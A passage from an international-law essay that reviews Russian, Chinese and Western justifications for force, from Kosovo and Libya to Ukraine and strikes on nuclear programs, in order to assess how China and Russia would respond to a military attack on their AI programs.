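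Corten and Koutroulis raise six objections, most of them to the third step. They find that most states have avoided the theory that an abused population may secede, even when recognizing Kosovo. They also argue that the two "republics" were not states, because what power they had came from Russian money, weapons and diplomacy. No other state had recognized them before Russia did.

Recognizing the breakaway regions was central to Russia's argument because it recast a civil conflict in Ukraine as an attack by one state on another. If that were enough to justify force, any government could recognize a rebel province and send an army to defend it days later. Other states had condemned earlier interventions in which a government claimed to be helping local authorities that it had chosen itself, such as the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956.

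Corten and Koutroulis also cite a note to the UN's 1974 definition of aggression, under which the word "state" applies regardless of recognition. This objection is weaker, as they partly acknowledge. The drafters wanted to protect states that others refused to recognize, such as Israel, and weren't thinking of governments that recognized a territory in order to fight for it.

The timing of Russia's claims is a more serious problem. Under the Minsk agreements of 2015, Moscow had accepted that Donetsk and Luhansk were regions of Ukraine and had reaffirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity. Yet it justified the invasion by citing Ukraine's actions over the previous eight years. Corten and Koutroulis point out that Russia used the same alleged atrocities both as the reason for the regions' secession and as the armed attack on the resulting states. The atrocities would therefore have had to occur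 both before and after the two states came into existence.

Without a clear armed attack, nobody can judge whether Russia's response was proportionate. Even if all five steps of the argument were sound, they would support defending only two regions in eastern Ukraine, but Russian troops also advanced on Kyiv from Belarus.

#### Russia's defense of itself

Putin's second argument most resembles the case for attacking an AI program. He said that NATO's military presence near Russia would grow into a permanent and unacceptable threat, and that conflict with hostile forces in Ukraine was "only a matter of time". He claimed that those forces also wanted nuclear weapons. He called all this a danger to Russia's existence and said that his opponents had crossed a red line.

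Russia's best argument is that it had to act before NATO put bases and missiles in Ukraine, because removing them afterwards would have required a much larger war. This resembles the *Tallinn Manual*'s argument about the last chance to defend oneself. It runs into the same difficulty, which is that nobody had decided to attack Russia.

In the journal editorial *Russia's attack on Ukraine and the jus ad bellum*, Green, Henderson and Ruys (2022) find no evidence that NATO was about to attack. Its members had few forces near their eastern borders, while Russia had massed about 130,000 troops around Ukraine. They observe that Putin described the NATO threat as one that would keep growing, without calling it imminent, and they compare his reasoning to the preemption policy that President George W. Bush published in 2002.

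Putin came closer to an ordinary claim of preemption when he spoke of Ukraine itself and said that Russia had no other means of defense. But Ukraine had no obvious reason to start a war with Russia, which had about five times as many armored vehicles and ten times as many military aircraft, according to an estimate cited by Green and colleagues. In March Russia also accused the United States of funding biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and the UN's disarmament chief replied that she knew of no such program.

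Lawyers disagree about whether Russia was making a legal claim. Green and colleagues treat Putin's words about NATO as a claim of individual self-defense against a remote threat. Corten and Koutroulis think the language may be too vague to be more than a statement of policy, though they don't rule out a new legal doctrine.

The evidence is mixed on whether Russia claimed a right to strike first in Ukraine. Putin called Russia's actions "self-defence against the threats posed to us", and Moscow attached those words to a formal notice under Article 51, which makes them hard to dismiss as rhetoric. But Russia never separated this argument from the defense of the Donbas, or explained how distant a threat could be and still justify force. In September 2022 it annexed four Ukrainian regions, after which it could have claimed that Ukraine was attacking Russian soil. Corten and Koutroulis found no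 new notice of self-defense by the end of that year.

Scholars who study the causes of the war have less reason for caution. The 2025 article *Putin's Preventive War* uses the theory of preventive war to explain the invasion. A government can fight for preventive reasons without claiming that the law permits it, so this account may be right about Putin's motives even if Russia never adopted a legal doctrine of prevention.

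#### The allegation of genocide

Putin also said that Russia had to stop a genocide in the Donbas. Ukraine responded by suing Russia at the International Court of Justice under the 1948 Genocide Convention, arguing that there had been no genocide and that the convention gave Russia no right to invade.

Russia answered that its only legal basis was Article 51 and customary law. It told the Court that the talk of genocide described the general humanitarian situation. This was convenient, because the Court would have no jurisdiction over the invasion without a claim under the convention. But it also matched Russia's approach in 2008, when it accused Georgia of atrocities and then relied on self-defense alone.

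In March 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine and said it was doubtful that the Genocide Convention authorizes force against another country to stop an alleged genocide. In 2024 the Court ruled that it had no jurisdiction to decide whether the invasion had breached the convention. Russia has claimed in public that the invasion protects people from genocide, but has avoided that argument in legal documents. Moscow would have trouble making it as a legal argument, given its criticism of NATO's war over Kosovo.

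#### How other states reacted

Very few governments accepted Russia's case. On March 2, 2022, the UN General Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to deplore Russia's aggression as a violation of Article 2(4). By Corten and Koutroulis's count, Syria was the only other state that clearly endorsed Russia's legal arguments. Some states that abstained, including Bolivia, still criticized the invasion.

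The vote doesn't show which of Russia's arguments each government had considered. Corten and Koutroulis conclude that the condemnation was broad enough to cover all of them. This seems right for the 141 states that voted in favor, since a state can't call an invasion a breach of Article 2(4) and also accept it as lawful self-defense. The abstentions are harder to interpret because 21 of the 35 abstaining governments never explained theirs.

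Other states overwhelmingly rejected Russia's reading of self-defense, so a later attacker can't cite the invasion of Ukraine as a precedent that changed customary law.

### A general right, or exceptions for Russia?

Russia has not claimed that every state may use preventive force against a dangerous rival. The Foreign Ministry's test for terrorist attacks comes closest to a general rule, but it requires that the first attack has already taken place. Baluyevsky and Ivanov went further, but they were also talking about terrorists.

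In 2022 Putin went beyond terrorism and described a threat from other states that might not become serious for years. He presented the danger as particular to Russia and offered no general rule that other states could invoke. Moscow has continued to object when others make similar arguments. In December 2025 the Foreign Ministry issued a formal response after NATO's top military officer said that preemptive strikes could count as defensive (Zakharova, 2025, *Statement by Foreign Ministry Spokeswoman Maria Zakharova regarding statements by the Chair*). Five months later Putin joined Xi in condemning plans for preemptive and preventive missile strikes.

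Russia's practice is therefore better described as making exceptions for itself. *In the Name of State Sovereignty*, a study of how Russia has justified its wars, similarly finds that Russian leaders since the Soviet collapse have generally rejected preventive war, but have sometimes used language very close to that of preventive war when this served their foreign policy.

#### What an attacker could say back to Moscow

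No Russian official seems to have applied any of these arguments to AI, so the comparisons below are inferences. A government that wanted to attack a Russian AI program could borrow several of them:

| Russian argument | How an attacker could use it | What the attacker would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict is "only a matter of time", and the enemy wants a decisive weapon (2022) | Russia will threaten its rivals' existence once it has superintelligence | Evidence that Moscow has decided to attack |
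| A government is "unable or unwilling" to stop attacks from its territory (2002) | Russia can't or won't control AI systems that are causing harm abroad | Harm grave enough to be an armed attack |
| A state need not wait when it knows of a threat (2005) | Nobody should have to wait for a dangerous training run to finish | An earlier attack from the same source, under the Foreign Ministry's own test |

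Russia's 2022 argument for invading Ukraine best fits an attack on a national AI program. An attacker could cite data centers instead of NATO bases and keep most of Putin's reasoning, including the red line and the claim that there was no other way. That would embarrass Moscow, but it would not make the attack lawful, because most other states rejected the reasoning when Russia used it. Moscow could also answer as Shevardnadze did in 2002, that Article 51 requires an attack and there had not been one.

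That answer would be much weaker while Russia is fighting in Ukraine, because Ukraine is the victim of an actual armed attack. If Russian forces were using a data center to run their war, Ukraine or a state helping it at its request could have a case for striking the building without relying on Putin's arguments for striking first. That case would rest on the data center's use in the war rather than on what its AI might become.

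## Whether protecting people can justify force: Kosovo and Libya

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on March 24, 1999, although Yugoslavia had not attacked any NATO member and the Security Council had not authorized force. NATO governments said they were saving people from the Yugoslav government. China and Russia rejected this justification. In 2011 they let the Council authorize force to protect civilians in Libya, but they soon complained that NATO had abused the authorization.

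### NATO's case for bombing Yugoslavia

Kosovo was a province of Serbia, which was then part of Yugoslavia, and most of its people were ethnic Albanians. The Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milosevic, had revoked Kosovo's autonomy about ten years before the war. In 1998 his forces began fighting the Kosovo Liberation Army, an armed separatist group, and drove hundreds of thousands of civilians from their homes.

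That September the Security Council, acting under Chapter VII, demanded a ceasefire in Resolution 1199. China abstained and the other fourteen members voted in favor, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Demands All Parties End Hostilities and Maintain a Ceasefire* (1998). In October the Council passed Resolution 1203, which endorsed agreements limiting Yugoslav forces in Kosovo and admitting outside monitors. Neither resolution authorized force.

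On the day the bombing began, the NATO governments defended it at the UN Security Council's *3988th Meeting* (1999). Britain made the most developed legal argument. Its ambassador, Jeremy Greenstock, said the bombing was legal as "an exceptional measure to prevent an overwhelming humanitarian catastrophe". He said that there was convincing evidence of an imminent catastrophe, that every means short of force had failed, and that NATO would use the minimum force necessary. By his account, over 2,000 people had died in Kosovo since March 1998 and more than 300,000 had fled.

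The other allies were vaguer about the law. The American representative, Peter Burleigh, called the bombing "justified and necessary". He cited Yugoslavia's defiance of the Council and the danger to neighboring countries, but claimed no general right to use force for humanitarian reasons. The Dutch ambassador, Peter van Walsum, said his government would have preferred a resolution. He blamed its absence on "one or two permanent members" with a rigid idea of what counts as domestic affairs. Two days later he argued that the bombing followed directly from Resolution 1203.

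An argument based on Resolution 1203 works only if the Council has already called the situation a threat to peace and made demands. A government would need the much more ambitious British argument to justify attacking an AI program the Council had never discussed.

### The Chinese and Russian objections

Sergei Lavrov, then Russia's UN ambassador, replied that the humanitarian arguments had no basis in the Charter. He quoted the UN's 1974 definition of aggression, under which no consideration "of whatever nature" can justify aggression. He predicted that the bombing itself would have devastating humanitarian consequences. President Boris Yeltsin, whose statement Lavrov read out, suspended Russia's participation in NATO's partnership program and reserved the right to take military measures if the conflict grew.

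China's ambassador, Qin Huasun, was president of the Council that month. He called Kosovo an internal matter for Yugoslavia and said China opposed interference in other states "under whatever pretext or in whatever form". He said only the Council could decide that a situation threatened international peace. China also had domestic reasons for this view. In *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade*, a report for the US Congress, Dumbaugh (2000) notes that the Chinese press likened Kosovo's separatists to those in Tibet, Xinjiang and Taiwan.

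Lavrov's prediction is hard to assess. Van Walsum conceded that by May there were many more refugees than before the bombing, but he said no civilized government could have foreseen how ferociously Belgrade would drive out the Albanians. Lavrov could reply that NATO had made things worse, and NATO could reply that Milosevic had planned the expulsions anyway. A government that uses force to prevent a catastrophe may never be able to show what would have happened if it had waited.

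#### The vote of March 26

Russia and Belarus, joined by India, put forward a draft resolution that called the bombing a flagrant violation of the Charter and demanded that it stop. At the UN Security Council's *3989th Meeting* (1999), only China, Namibia and Russia voted for it. The other twelve members, seven of them outside NATO, voted against. *Russia's Move To End Strikes Loses* (Miller, 1999) reports that the margin surprised many diplomats. Even with the necessary nine votes, the draft would have faced an American, British or French veto.

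NATO's supporters can fairly say that most of the Security Council refused to condemn the war. Slovenia's ambassador, Danilo Türk, said that the Charter gives the Council "primary but not exclusive responsibility" for peace, and that the Council had stayed silent about some earlier operations by regional organizations. But a government could oppose the draft resolution condemning the war without accepting a new right to use force. Malaysia voted against the draft because it left out what Yugoslav forces were doing, and said in the same speech that any force should have the Council's approval. In 2000 the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, rejected the "so-called" right of humanitarian intervention.

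Lavrov also said that nobody had vetoed an authorization to use force because nobody had proposed one, "not even in the corridors" with Russia. NATO's defenders found this hard to answer. The allies evidently expected a veto, and they were probably right, but their complaint that the Council was blocked would have been stronger if they had asked it for authorization.

### The bombing of the Chinese embassy

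Around midnight on May 7, 1999, an American B-2 bomber from Missouri dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The bombs killed three journalists: Shao Yunhuan of the Xinhua news agency, and Xu Xinghu and his wife Zhu Ying of the newspaper *Guangming Daily*. They injured more than twenty other people and wrecked the building. The bombing is a rare case of the United States using force against Chinese state property, and Beijing's response is well documented.

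Within hours, China issued a statement calling the bombing a gross encroachment on its sovereignty and a violation of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000). China also summoned the American ambassador, James Sasser, and asked for an emergency meeting of the Security Council, which began at 3:43 a.m. in New York.

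Council members disagreed about whether intent mattered. According to the United Nations' *China, at Security Council Meeting, Registers Strongest Possible Protest* (1999), Qin called the bombing "a crime of war" and said China reserved the right to take further measures. Van Walsum answered that nobody had targeted the embassy deliberately, so the Council could not condemn the bombing as a breach of diplomatic immunity or an attack on China. Qin called this absurd and said the bombing was a blatant violation of international law whether or not it was deliberate.

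A state can be responsible for a mistake, so Qin had a reasonable case. It is less clear that a mistaken strike can be an armed attack. In the *Oil Platforms* case, the judges gave weight to the lack of evidence that Iran had aimed its mines at the United States in particular. China never tested this point after the Belgrade bombing. The Foreign Ministry does not claim a right of self-defense in its accounts of China's response.

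#### Demands, protests and suspended contacts

On May 10 the Chinese foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, demanded a public apology, a full investigation, prompt publication of the results, and severe punishment of those responsible. China later demanded compensation as well. Also on May 10, it postponed high-level military contacts and talks on arms control, proliferation and international security, and suspended its human rights dialogue with the United States. In the following weeks, Dumbaugh writes, it also refused to let US Navy ships visit Hong Kong and did not resume negotiations on joining the World Trade Organization.

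Meanwhile, crowds threw rocks at the missions of the United States and other NATO countries in several Chinese cities. They trapped Sasser in his embassy for days, and fire badly damaged the US consul-general's residence in Chengdu. Vice President Hu Jintao said on television that the government supported lawful protests. Chinese authorities did not publicize the American apologies until May 11, and some Western reporters thought the delay had helped inflame the crowds.

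President Bill Clinton apologized publicly on May 10, and President Jiang Zemin took his call on May 14. That night the Security Council expressed "profound regrets" and called for a thorough investigation, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Expresses Profound Regrets over Bombing of Chinese Embassy* (1999). It did not condemn the bombing, and such statements need the agreement of every member, including the United States. But China's Foreign Ministry claims in *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing* that the Council condemned it.

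#### The American explanation

In June Clinton sent a senior diplomat, Thomas Pickering, to Beijing with the results of an American investigation. According to his presentation, published as *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999), the intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency about 300 meters away. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had the street address but needed exact coordinates. An intelligence officer estimated them by comparing building numbers on parallel streets and chose the embassy by mistake. Pickering called this method "totally inappropriate for precision targeting".

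The checks that should have caught the mistake all failed. China had moved its embassy in 1996, but American databases and the list of buildings that must not be hit still showed the old address. Officials in Europe and at the Pentagon reviewed the target using the same faulty data. One intelligence officer suspected that the target was the wrong building, though not that it was an embassy. He and others missed some of each other's calls, and his doubts never reached senior commanders.

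China found this unconvincing. Tang told Pickering that the Chinese government and people "cannot accept the conclusion that the bombing was a mistake", according to state media quoted in CBS News' *Envoy Fails To Soothe Beijing*. Chinese officials said the United States must have known where the embassy was, and that it updated its databases often and kept separate lists of targets and protected sites. They called it inconceivable that every review had failed.

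Pickering admitted some facts that help their case, including that American officials had visited the new embassy and that its address was in the phone book. Dumbaugh adds that it was the only target the CIA chose in the 78-day campaign. In October 1999 the British newspaper *The Observer* reported, citing unnamed NATO sources, that the strike was deliberate because the embassy was relaying Yugoslav military signals. The American and British governments denied it.

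The bombing of the Chinese embassy still seems more likely to have been an error than a deliberate attack. The United States needed China's help in the UN Security Council to end the war, and the official US account contains many details that embarrass the agencies that supplied them. China gave reasons to doubt that account but published no evidence of an order to hit the embassy.

#### Compensation

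On July 30 the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and paid in August. It called the money a "voluntary humanitarian payment" to avoid admitting legal liability. According to the *Los Angeles Times* article *U.S. to Pay $4.5 Million for Bombing of Chinese Embassy in Yugoslavia*, officials also worried that outright compensation might encourage similar claims. Beijing called it compensation anyway and described the bombing as an "internationally wrongful act", the legal term for a breach of international law that makes a state responsible.

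In December the United States agreed to pay China $28 million for the embassy building and its contents, subject to approval by Congress. China agreed to pay $2.87 million for the damage to American missions. CCAS's *May 7 Marks the Anniversary of the "Mistaken" Targeting*, a note from an Indian research center, says that China received the $28 million.

Dumbaugh writes that the December agreement presumed China would make no further demands for explanation or punishment. But when the CIA fired one officer and reprimanded six managers in April 2000, China again rejected the American account and repeated its demand for punishment.

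Beijing first protested and made a legal claim, then issued specific demands and froze some contacts. Within ten weeks it was negotiating over money. China did not break off relations or use force, and it signed a trade deal with Washington in November, before the two sides had settled the property claims. But it has never accepted that the bombing was an accident. The *Columbia Journalism Review* reports that on the 25th anniversary in 2024, Xi Jinping wrote in an article about Serbia that China would "never allow such tragic history to repeat itself".

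### The responsibility to protect

After Kosovo, governments looked for a way to respond to mass atrocities without leaving the decision to whichever countries had the military power to intervene. At a UN summit in 2005, they agreed that each state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They also said they were prepared to act collectively through the Security Council, case by case, if peaceful means were inadequate and a government was "manifestly failing" to protect its population.

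China and Russia could accept this because it preserved their vetoes. In its position paper that year, China agreed that a massive humanitarian crisis was a legitimate international concern, but warned against reckless intervention and said the Council should decide on any response. The 2005 agreement gave states no right to act without the Council, so on the main legal question it supports Lavrov's position in 1999 more than Greenstock's.

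### Libya

In February 2011 the Libyan ruler Muammar Gaddafi used troops against protesters, and an armed rebellion followed. China and Russia joined a unanimous UN Security Council vote for an arms embargo and a referral to the International Criminal Court. By mid-March Gaddafi's forces were close to the rebel city of Benghazi, and he had promised to show its defenders no mercy. The Arab League asked the Council for a no-fly zone.

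On March 17 the Council adopted Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with China, Russia, Brazil, Germany and India abstaining. The resolution demanded a ceasefire and banned flights over Libya. It also authorized states to take "all necessary measures", the Council's usual phrase for permitting force, to protect "civilians and civilian populated areas under threat of attack". It excluded a foreign occupation force "of any form", but did not specify which targets were allowed or when the permission would expire.

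China said it opposed the use of force in international relations and had serious difficulty with parts of the Libya resolution. It said it abstained because it attached great importance to the views of the Arab League and the African Union. Russia said it supported protecting civilians and would not block the resolution, though it would have preferred one that only called for a ceasefire. Both complained that the sponsors had not answered their questions. Russia had asked how the no-fly zone would be enforced and what limits would apply to the use of force, and it warned that the resolution could allow large-scale intervention.

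#### From protecting civilians to regime change

The bombing began on March 19, soon stopped the advance on Benghazi, and continued for seven months. In April the African Union proposed a truce, which Gaddafi accepted and the rebels refused because it left him in power. That month the American, British and French leaders wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. France later admitted dropping weapons to the rebels. In October a NATO strike hit Gaddafi's convoy as he fled the city of Sirte, and rebels captured and killed him.

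China and Russia argued that NATO had used a mandate to protect civilians in Libya as permission to fight for one side in a civil war. Within days of the resolution's adoption, Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, had compared it to a medieval call for a crusade. President Dmitry Medvedev, who had decided not to veto the resolution, publicly rebuked him for the remark, but Russian officials increasingly shared Putin's view.

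Western governments replied that NATO had acted within the Council's broad wording, which excluded only an occupation. They argued that Gaddafi's army was the main threat to civilians and would remain one as long as he commanded it and ignored the ceasefire. Bombing his command posts and tanks, even far from Benghazi, therefore protected people. American officials also argued that the resolution allowed states to arm the rebels, because it authorized protective measures "notwithstanding" the arms embargo.

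This reply is a better defense of most of the air campaign than critics admit. China and Russia knew the resolution's wording was broad because they had asked about its scope, and either could have vetoed it. But the mandate was to protect civilians, whichever side threatened them. By autumn the rebels, with NATO's help, were besieging Sirte, a city loyal to Gaddafi, and were the main danger to its residents. In 2016 a British parliamentary committee concluded that the intervention to protect civilians had drifted into regime change.

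The mandate also had no end date, so China and Russia could not end it by themselves once the campaign had begun. Ending it required a new resolution, which Britain, France or the United States could veto. The Council ended the mandate only after Gaddafi was dead.

### The vetoes on Syria

On October 4, 2011, China and Russia vetoed a draft Security Council resolution condemning the Syrian government's violent repression of protests. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said the Council could not consider Syria separately from events in Libya. The two governments vetoed another draft in February 2012, although the other thirteen members supported it, and a third that July. In 2014 they blocked a referral of Syria to the International Criminal Court.

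None of these drafts authorized force. The October draft mentioned only possible measures under the Charter article on non-military sanctions, and the February draft stated that nothing in it authorized military action. So Libya can't fully explain the vetoes as a matter of law. China and Russia could answer that the Libyan war had also started with a resolution on sanctions, three weeks before the one on force. The February draft also supported an Arab League plan for a political transition, which looked to them like regime change by other means.

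Russia had other reasons to protect the Syrian government, which bought Russian weapons and gave Russia a naval base at Tartus. China had less at stake in Syria and had rarely used its veto until then, so the Libyan experience perhaps explains China's votes better than Russia's. Both countries continued to support UN peacekeeping missions with orders to protect civilians, usually where the host government had agreed to the mission.

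Western governments sometimes used force without the Council's authorization. In April 2018, after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed a research center near Damascus and two sites near Homs that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. Britain again claimed a right of humanitarian intervention. Russia called the strikes aggression, and its draft resolution condemning them won three votes, including China's.

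The 2018 strikes on Syria are probably the closest precedent for attacking a laboratory to protect people. But the attackers could point to chemical weapons that had already killed civilians, and even then most of their allies praised the strikes without adopting Britain's legal argument.

### "Responsible protection"

In 2012 Ruan Zongze, a vice president of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's think tank, proposed a stricter version of the doctrine, which he called "responsible protection". Brazil had made a similar proposal, "responsibility while protecting", a few months earlier. Ruan set out six conditions:

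1. Intervention must protect the people of a country, not a political party or an armed group.
2. Only the Security Council can authorize it.
3. Diplomacy must come first, with force as a last resort.
4. Its purpose must be to prevent or relieve a humanitarian disaster, not to overthrow a government.
5. Those who intervene must help rebuild the country afterwards.
6. The UN must supervise the operation, evaluate the results and hold the participants accountable.

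Most of these conditions respond directly to the intervention in Libya. Some are sensible on any view, since the Council has little control over how states use a mandate after granting it. But China could also use them to justify refusing almost any intervention. A campaign that stops a government from killing its people will nearly always help that government's enemies, so a strict reading of the first and fourth conditions could rule out most effective action. Beijing has not formally adopted the proposal, so it is better evidence of how Chinese officials think about protection than of China's legal position.

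### A strike to protect humanity

A government that bombed a Chinese or Russian data center might say it had saved the world from an AI system nobody could control. Any account of how Beijing and Moscow would reply is inference, but they have answered similar claims before.

China and Russia would almost certainly say that the responsibility to protect did not apply, because it covers four kinds of atrocity and training a dangerous AI model is none of them. They would add that the 2005 agreement requires a Security Council decision, which the attacker did not have. Lavrov's quotation from the definition of aggression would also apply, since considerations "of whatever nature" include a fear of extinction.

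The attacker would have to rely on Britain's argument, which fits badly. Greenstock could point to people already dead and villages already burning. Britain's 2013 restatement of its test required convincing evidence, "generally accepted by the international community as a whole", of extreme humanitarian distress, but experts disagree about whether superintelligence would kill anyone. The British doctrine was not written for harm that has yet to begin, though an attacker could make the serious moral point that if everyone waits for victims, there may be nobody left to save.

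China would probably also call the humanitarian motive a pretext, particularly if the attacker had its own program to build superintelligence. Russia would too, though an attacker could cite Russia's own claims to be protecting people in Georgia and Ukraine.

The embassy bombing suggests that China might first claim that its sovereignty had been violated, demand an emergency Council meeting, and call for punishment and compensation. It also suggests that China would give little weight to an attacker's good intentions, even if the deaths were a mistake. But it is weak evidence that China would stop at those demands. In 1999 the target was in a third country, the United States said the bombing was an accident, and its president apologized. None of these mitigating facts would apply to a deliberate attack on Chinese soil, and China is far more powerful now than it was then.

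Security Council authorization would change whether an attack was legal, but Beijing and Moscow could veto it for attacks on their own programs. An attacker might argue, as van Walsum did, that a veto should not mean letting a catastrophe happen. Lavrov's 1999 answer would then be relevant, because a government that never asked the Council can't easily blame it for refusing. But asking would warn the target, which could move its chips or copy its model elsewhere before the attack.

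If China and Russia did agree to the use of force against a smaller country's AI program, after Libya they would probably insist on a resolution that named the facilities, set an end date and ruled out a change of government. Such a resolution might be enough for a strike on a single large data center. But if the model's weights had already been copied to other sites, the states carrying out the strike would need permission to find and destroy the copies wherever they were, and China and Russia would have reason to fear another open-ended mandate.

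## Whether a dangerous program can be attacked before it is used

A government that attacked a rival's AI program to prevent a later threat would be following the example of past attacks on nuclear programs. China and Russia have condemned those attacks for decades, and their objections are the closest evidence of how they would judge a strike on AI. But in the 1960s the United States considered attacking China's nuclear program, and the Soviet Union later hinted that it might do the same.

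### When China was the target

#### American plans, 1963–64

Mao Zedong authorized a full-scale nuclear weapons program in January 1955. By 1963 President John F. Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be intolerable, and his officials were studying how to prevent it. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson 2000) reconstructs these discussions from declassified documents. Kennedy's arms control director recalled him musing that "an anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities, since there were only a couple.

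In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, listed ways to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. The options ranged from diplomatic pressure to sabotage, air attacks and a tactical nuclear weapon. In a covering memo, General Curtis LeMay called open force unrealistic because China might retaliate or break any promise made under pressure, and because the United States would find an attack hard to justify to the rest of the world. He thought the risks would be lower if Moscow cooperated.

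That July, Kennedy therefore had his envoy Averell Harriman ask the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whether he would act against the Chinese program or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and said China would become "more restrained" once it had the bomb. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed sending commandos. Kennedy asked whether planes carrying 300 to 500 men so far inland would not be shot down.

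Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, completed a thorough study of the options in April 1964. He saw some advantages in an attack, which would remove an immediate reason for India, and perhaps Japan, to build nuclear weapons. But the United States might not know where all the targets were. China would probably rebuild within four or five years, this time underground, and might strike Taiwan or American bases in the meantime. Johnson also expected a nuclear-armed China to remain cautious, so he did not think the danger justified the risks of an attack.

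He added that other countries might accept an attack if China were openly violating a worldwide arms control treaty, but he expected China to test a bomb before such a treaty existed.

On September 15, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson approved his advisers' recommendation to let China test a nuclear bomb rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". Johnson and his advisers still hoped for joint action with Moscow, but ten days later the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, showed no interest and treated a Chinese bomb as inevitable. China tested one on October 16. According to a cable published in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson 2001), Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, then challenged Washington to give him the means to destroy China's nuclear installations.

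American intelligence had made serious mistakes. As late as August 1964, analysts concluded that China would not test a bomb before the end of the year. They assumed the bomb would use plutonium made in a reactor at Baotou. China instead used highly enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that the analysts thought was behind schedule. Baotou, a leading target in the sabotage plans, had no such reactor. Estimates of a rival's progress in AI could go wrong in the same way.

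#### The Soviet soundings of 1969

By 1969 China and the Soviet Union were enemies. On March 2, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River. About 300 soldiers had hidden in foxholes there overnight under a plan Mao had approved, according to a study published by CNA, an American research organization. Chinese commanders had been preparing a "counter-attack" since the previous year, and Beijing blamed the violence "entirely and solely" on the Soviets. China had described its 1962 war with India in much the same way.

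More clashes followed. On August 18 Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working under diplomatic cover, asked a State Department official how Washington would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear weapons facilities. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969*, a collection of documents edited by Burr (2001), includes the record of their conversation. The State Department called the question a "curiosity" and put the chance of an attack at less than even. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, disagreed and wrote that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly".

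Nobody has established whether Davydov was testing American reactions to a real plan or trying to frighten China. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, news of the Soviet inquiries did convince Chinese leaders that the threat was serious. China put its small nuclear force on full alert, and by October its leaders had left Beijing.

China replied publicly on October 7 in its *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1969). It said that it had developed nuclear weapons for defense and would never use them first. If "war maniacs" raided its strategic sites, it said, "that will be war, that will be aggression", and 700 million Chinese would fight a revolutionary war.

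This statement appears to be the closest thing to an official Chinese position on attacks against a strategic technology program. It does not address how much damage a raid would do or whether the attacker had reason to be afraid. "Strategic sites" presumably meant nuclear facilities, but a government that now regards its largest AI laboratories as strategic could apply the same reasoning to them. Like Beijing's 1962 statement on the war with India, this one does not invoke Article 51.

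The same document announced that China would hold border talks with the Soviet Union. CIA analysts thought Beijing had "flinched", because it had dropped its demand that Moscow first recognize the old border treaties as unequal. So China threatened total resistance in public while it gave ground in practice. Expecting the same today would be risky, because China was then much weaker than the Soviet Union and had only a few nuclear weapons.

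The episode is weaker evidence about Soviet law, because Moscow never publicly claimed a right to destroy the Chinese program. Davydov's question shows at most that Moscow considered destroying it.

### Osirak and Resolution 487

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel said that Iraq meant to make nuclear weapons there, and that Israel had acted in self-defense before the reactor became radioactive and too dangerous to bomb. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. It had also accepted safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

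On June 19 the Security Council, including China, the Soviet Union and the United States, unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter. Moscow also blamed Washington, which had supplied the aircraft. The resolution imposed no sanctions, and the United States would not have accepted them.

Security Council Resolution 487 would be useful to China or Russia if someone attacked their AI programs. In it, the Council recognized the "inalienable sovereign right" of Iraq and all other states to set up programs of "technological and nuclear development" for peaceful purposes. The word "technological" could cover AI. But the same sentence also requires these programs to be consistent with preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, so the drafters were plainly thinking about reactors.

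The resolution also doesn't settle whether a state may ever strike first. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, based her criticism on Israel's failure to exhaust peaceful means. A government could therefore condemn the Osirak attack and still believe that a state may use force to stop an imminent attack. The vote does show that in 1981 no member of the Council, including the United States, Israel's closest ally, would defend the destruction of an unfinished reactor as lawful.

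### The strikes on Iran

That agreement had ended by June 2025. Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet. On June 21, US forces bombed the nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Fordow was Iran's main site for enriching uranium to 60 percent, which is far above what ordinary power reactors need and close to the level normally used in weapons.

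At the Council the next day, the American representative said the operation was meant to end a "rapidly escalating source of global insecurity" and to help Israel under the right of collective self-defense. According to the United Nations' *United States Bombing of Iran's Nuclear Facilities Marks 'Perilous Turn'*, she cited Iranian missile attacks on Israel, Americans killed by Iran and groups it supported, and an IAEA report that Iran was not complying with its safeguards obligations. Israel's ambassador said Iran had used negotiations as camouflage while it enriched uranium and built missiles.

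The two countries attacked again on February 28, 2026, after a third round of indirect talks between Washington and Tehran, while officials were preparing for more. This time their aims were broader and included Iran's missiles, its navy and the supply of weapons to its allies. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, called Iran's missile program and refusal to give up its nuclear ambitions a "grave and mounting danger". UN News' *Iran strikes 'squandered a chance for diplomacy'* quotes the Israeli ambassador, Danny Danon, as saying that Israel had to stop "an existential threat before it became irreversible".

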